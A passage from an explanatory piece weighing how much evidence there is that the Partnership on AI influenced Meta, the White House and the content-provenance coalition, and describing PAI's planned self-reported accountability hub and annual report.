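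Other claims in the timeline are weaker evidence of influence. Meta cited PAI's guidance on publishing research when it released a language model in 2022, and the White House cited PAI's work on documenting AI systems in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. These citations show that Meta and the White House found the work useful, but not that it changed their decisions. PAI also says that conversations at its 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on tracing where digital media comes from. PAI may well have helped by bringing the right people together, but the coalition's members might have met without it.

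Sam Gregory, director of the nonprofit WITNESS, told the MacArthur Foundation that social media companies had built their platforms without involving civil society and human rights defenders, and that this had contributed to harassment, disinformation and violence. His argument supports involving such groups early in AI, as PAI tries to do, but it does not show whether companies take their advice.

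PAI now plans to collect evidence on that. It has announced a public hub where organisations will report what they have done to make AI more responsible, and an annual report on whether those actions have had real effects. A working group that includes people from outside PAI's membership will guide the report's methods. Since the organisations will supply the information themselves, the reliability of the evidence will depend largely on whether the working group checks it.
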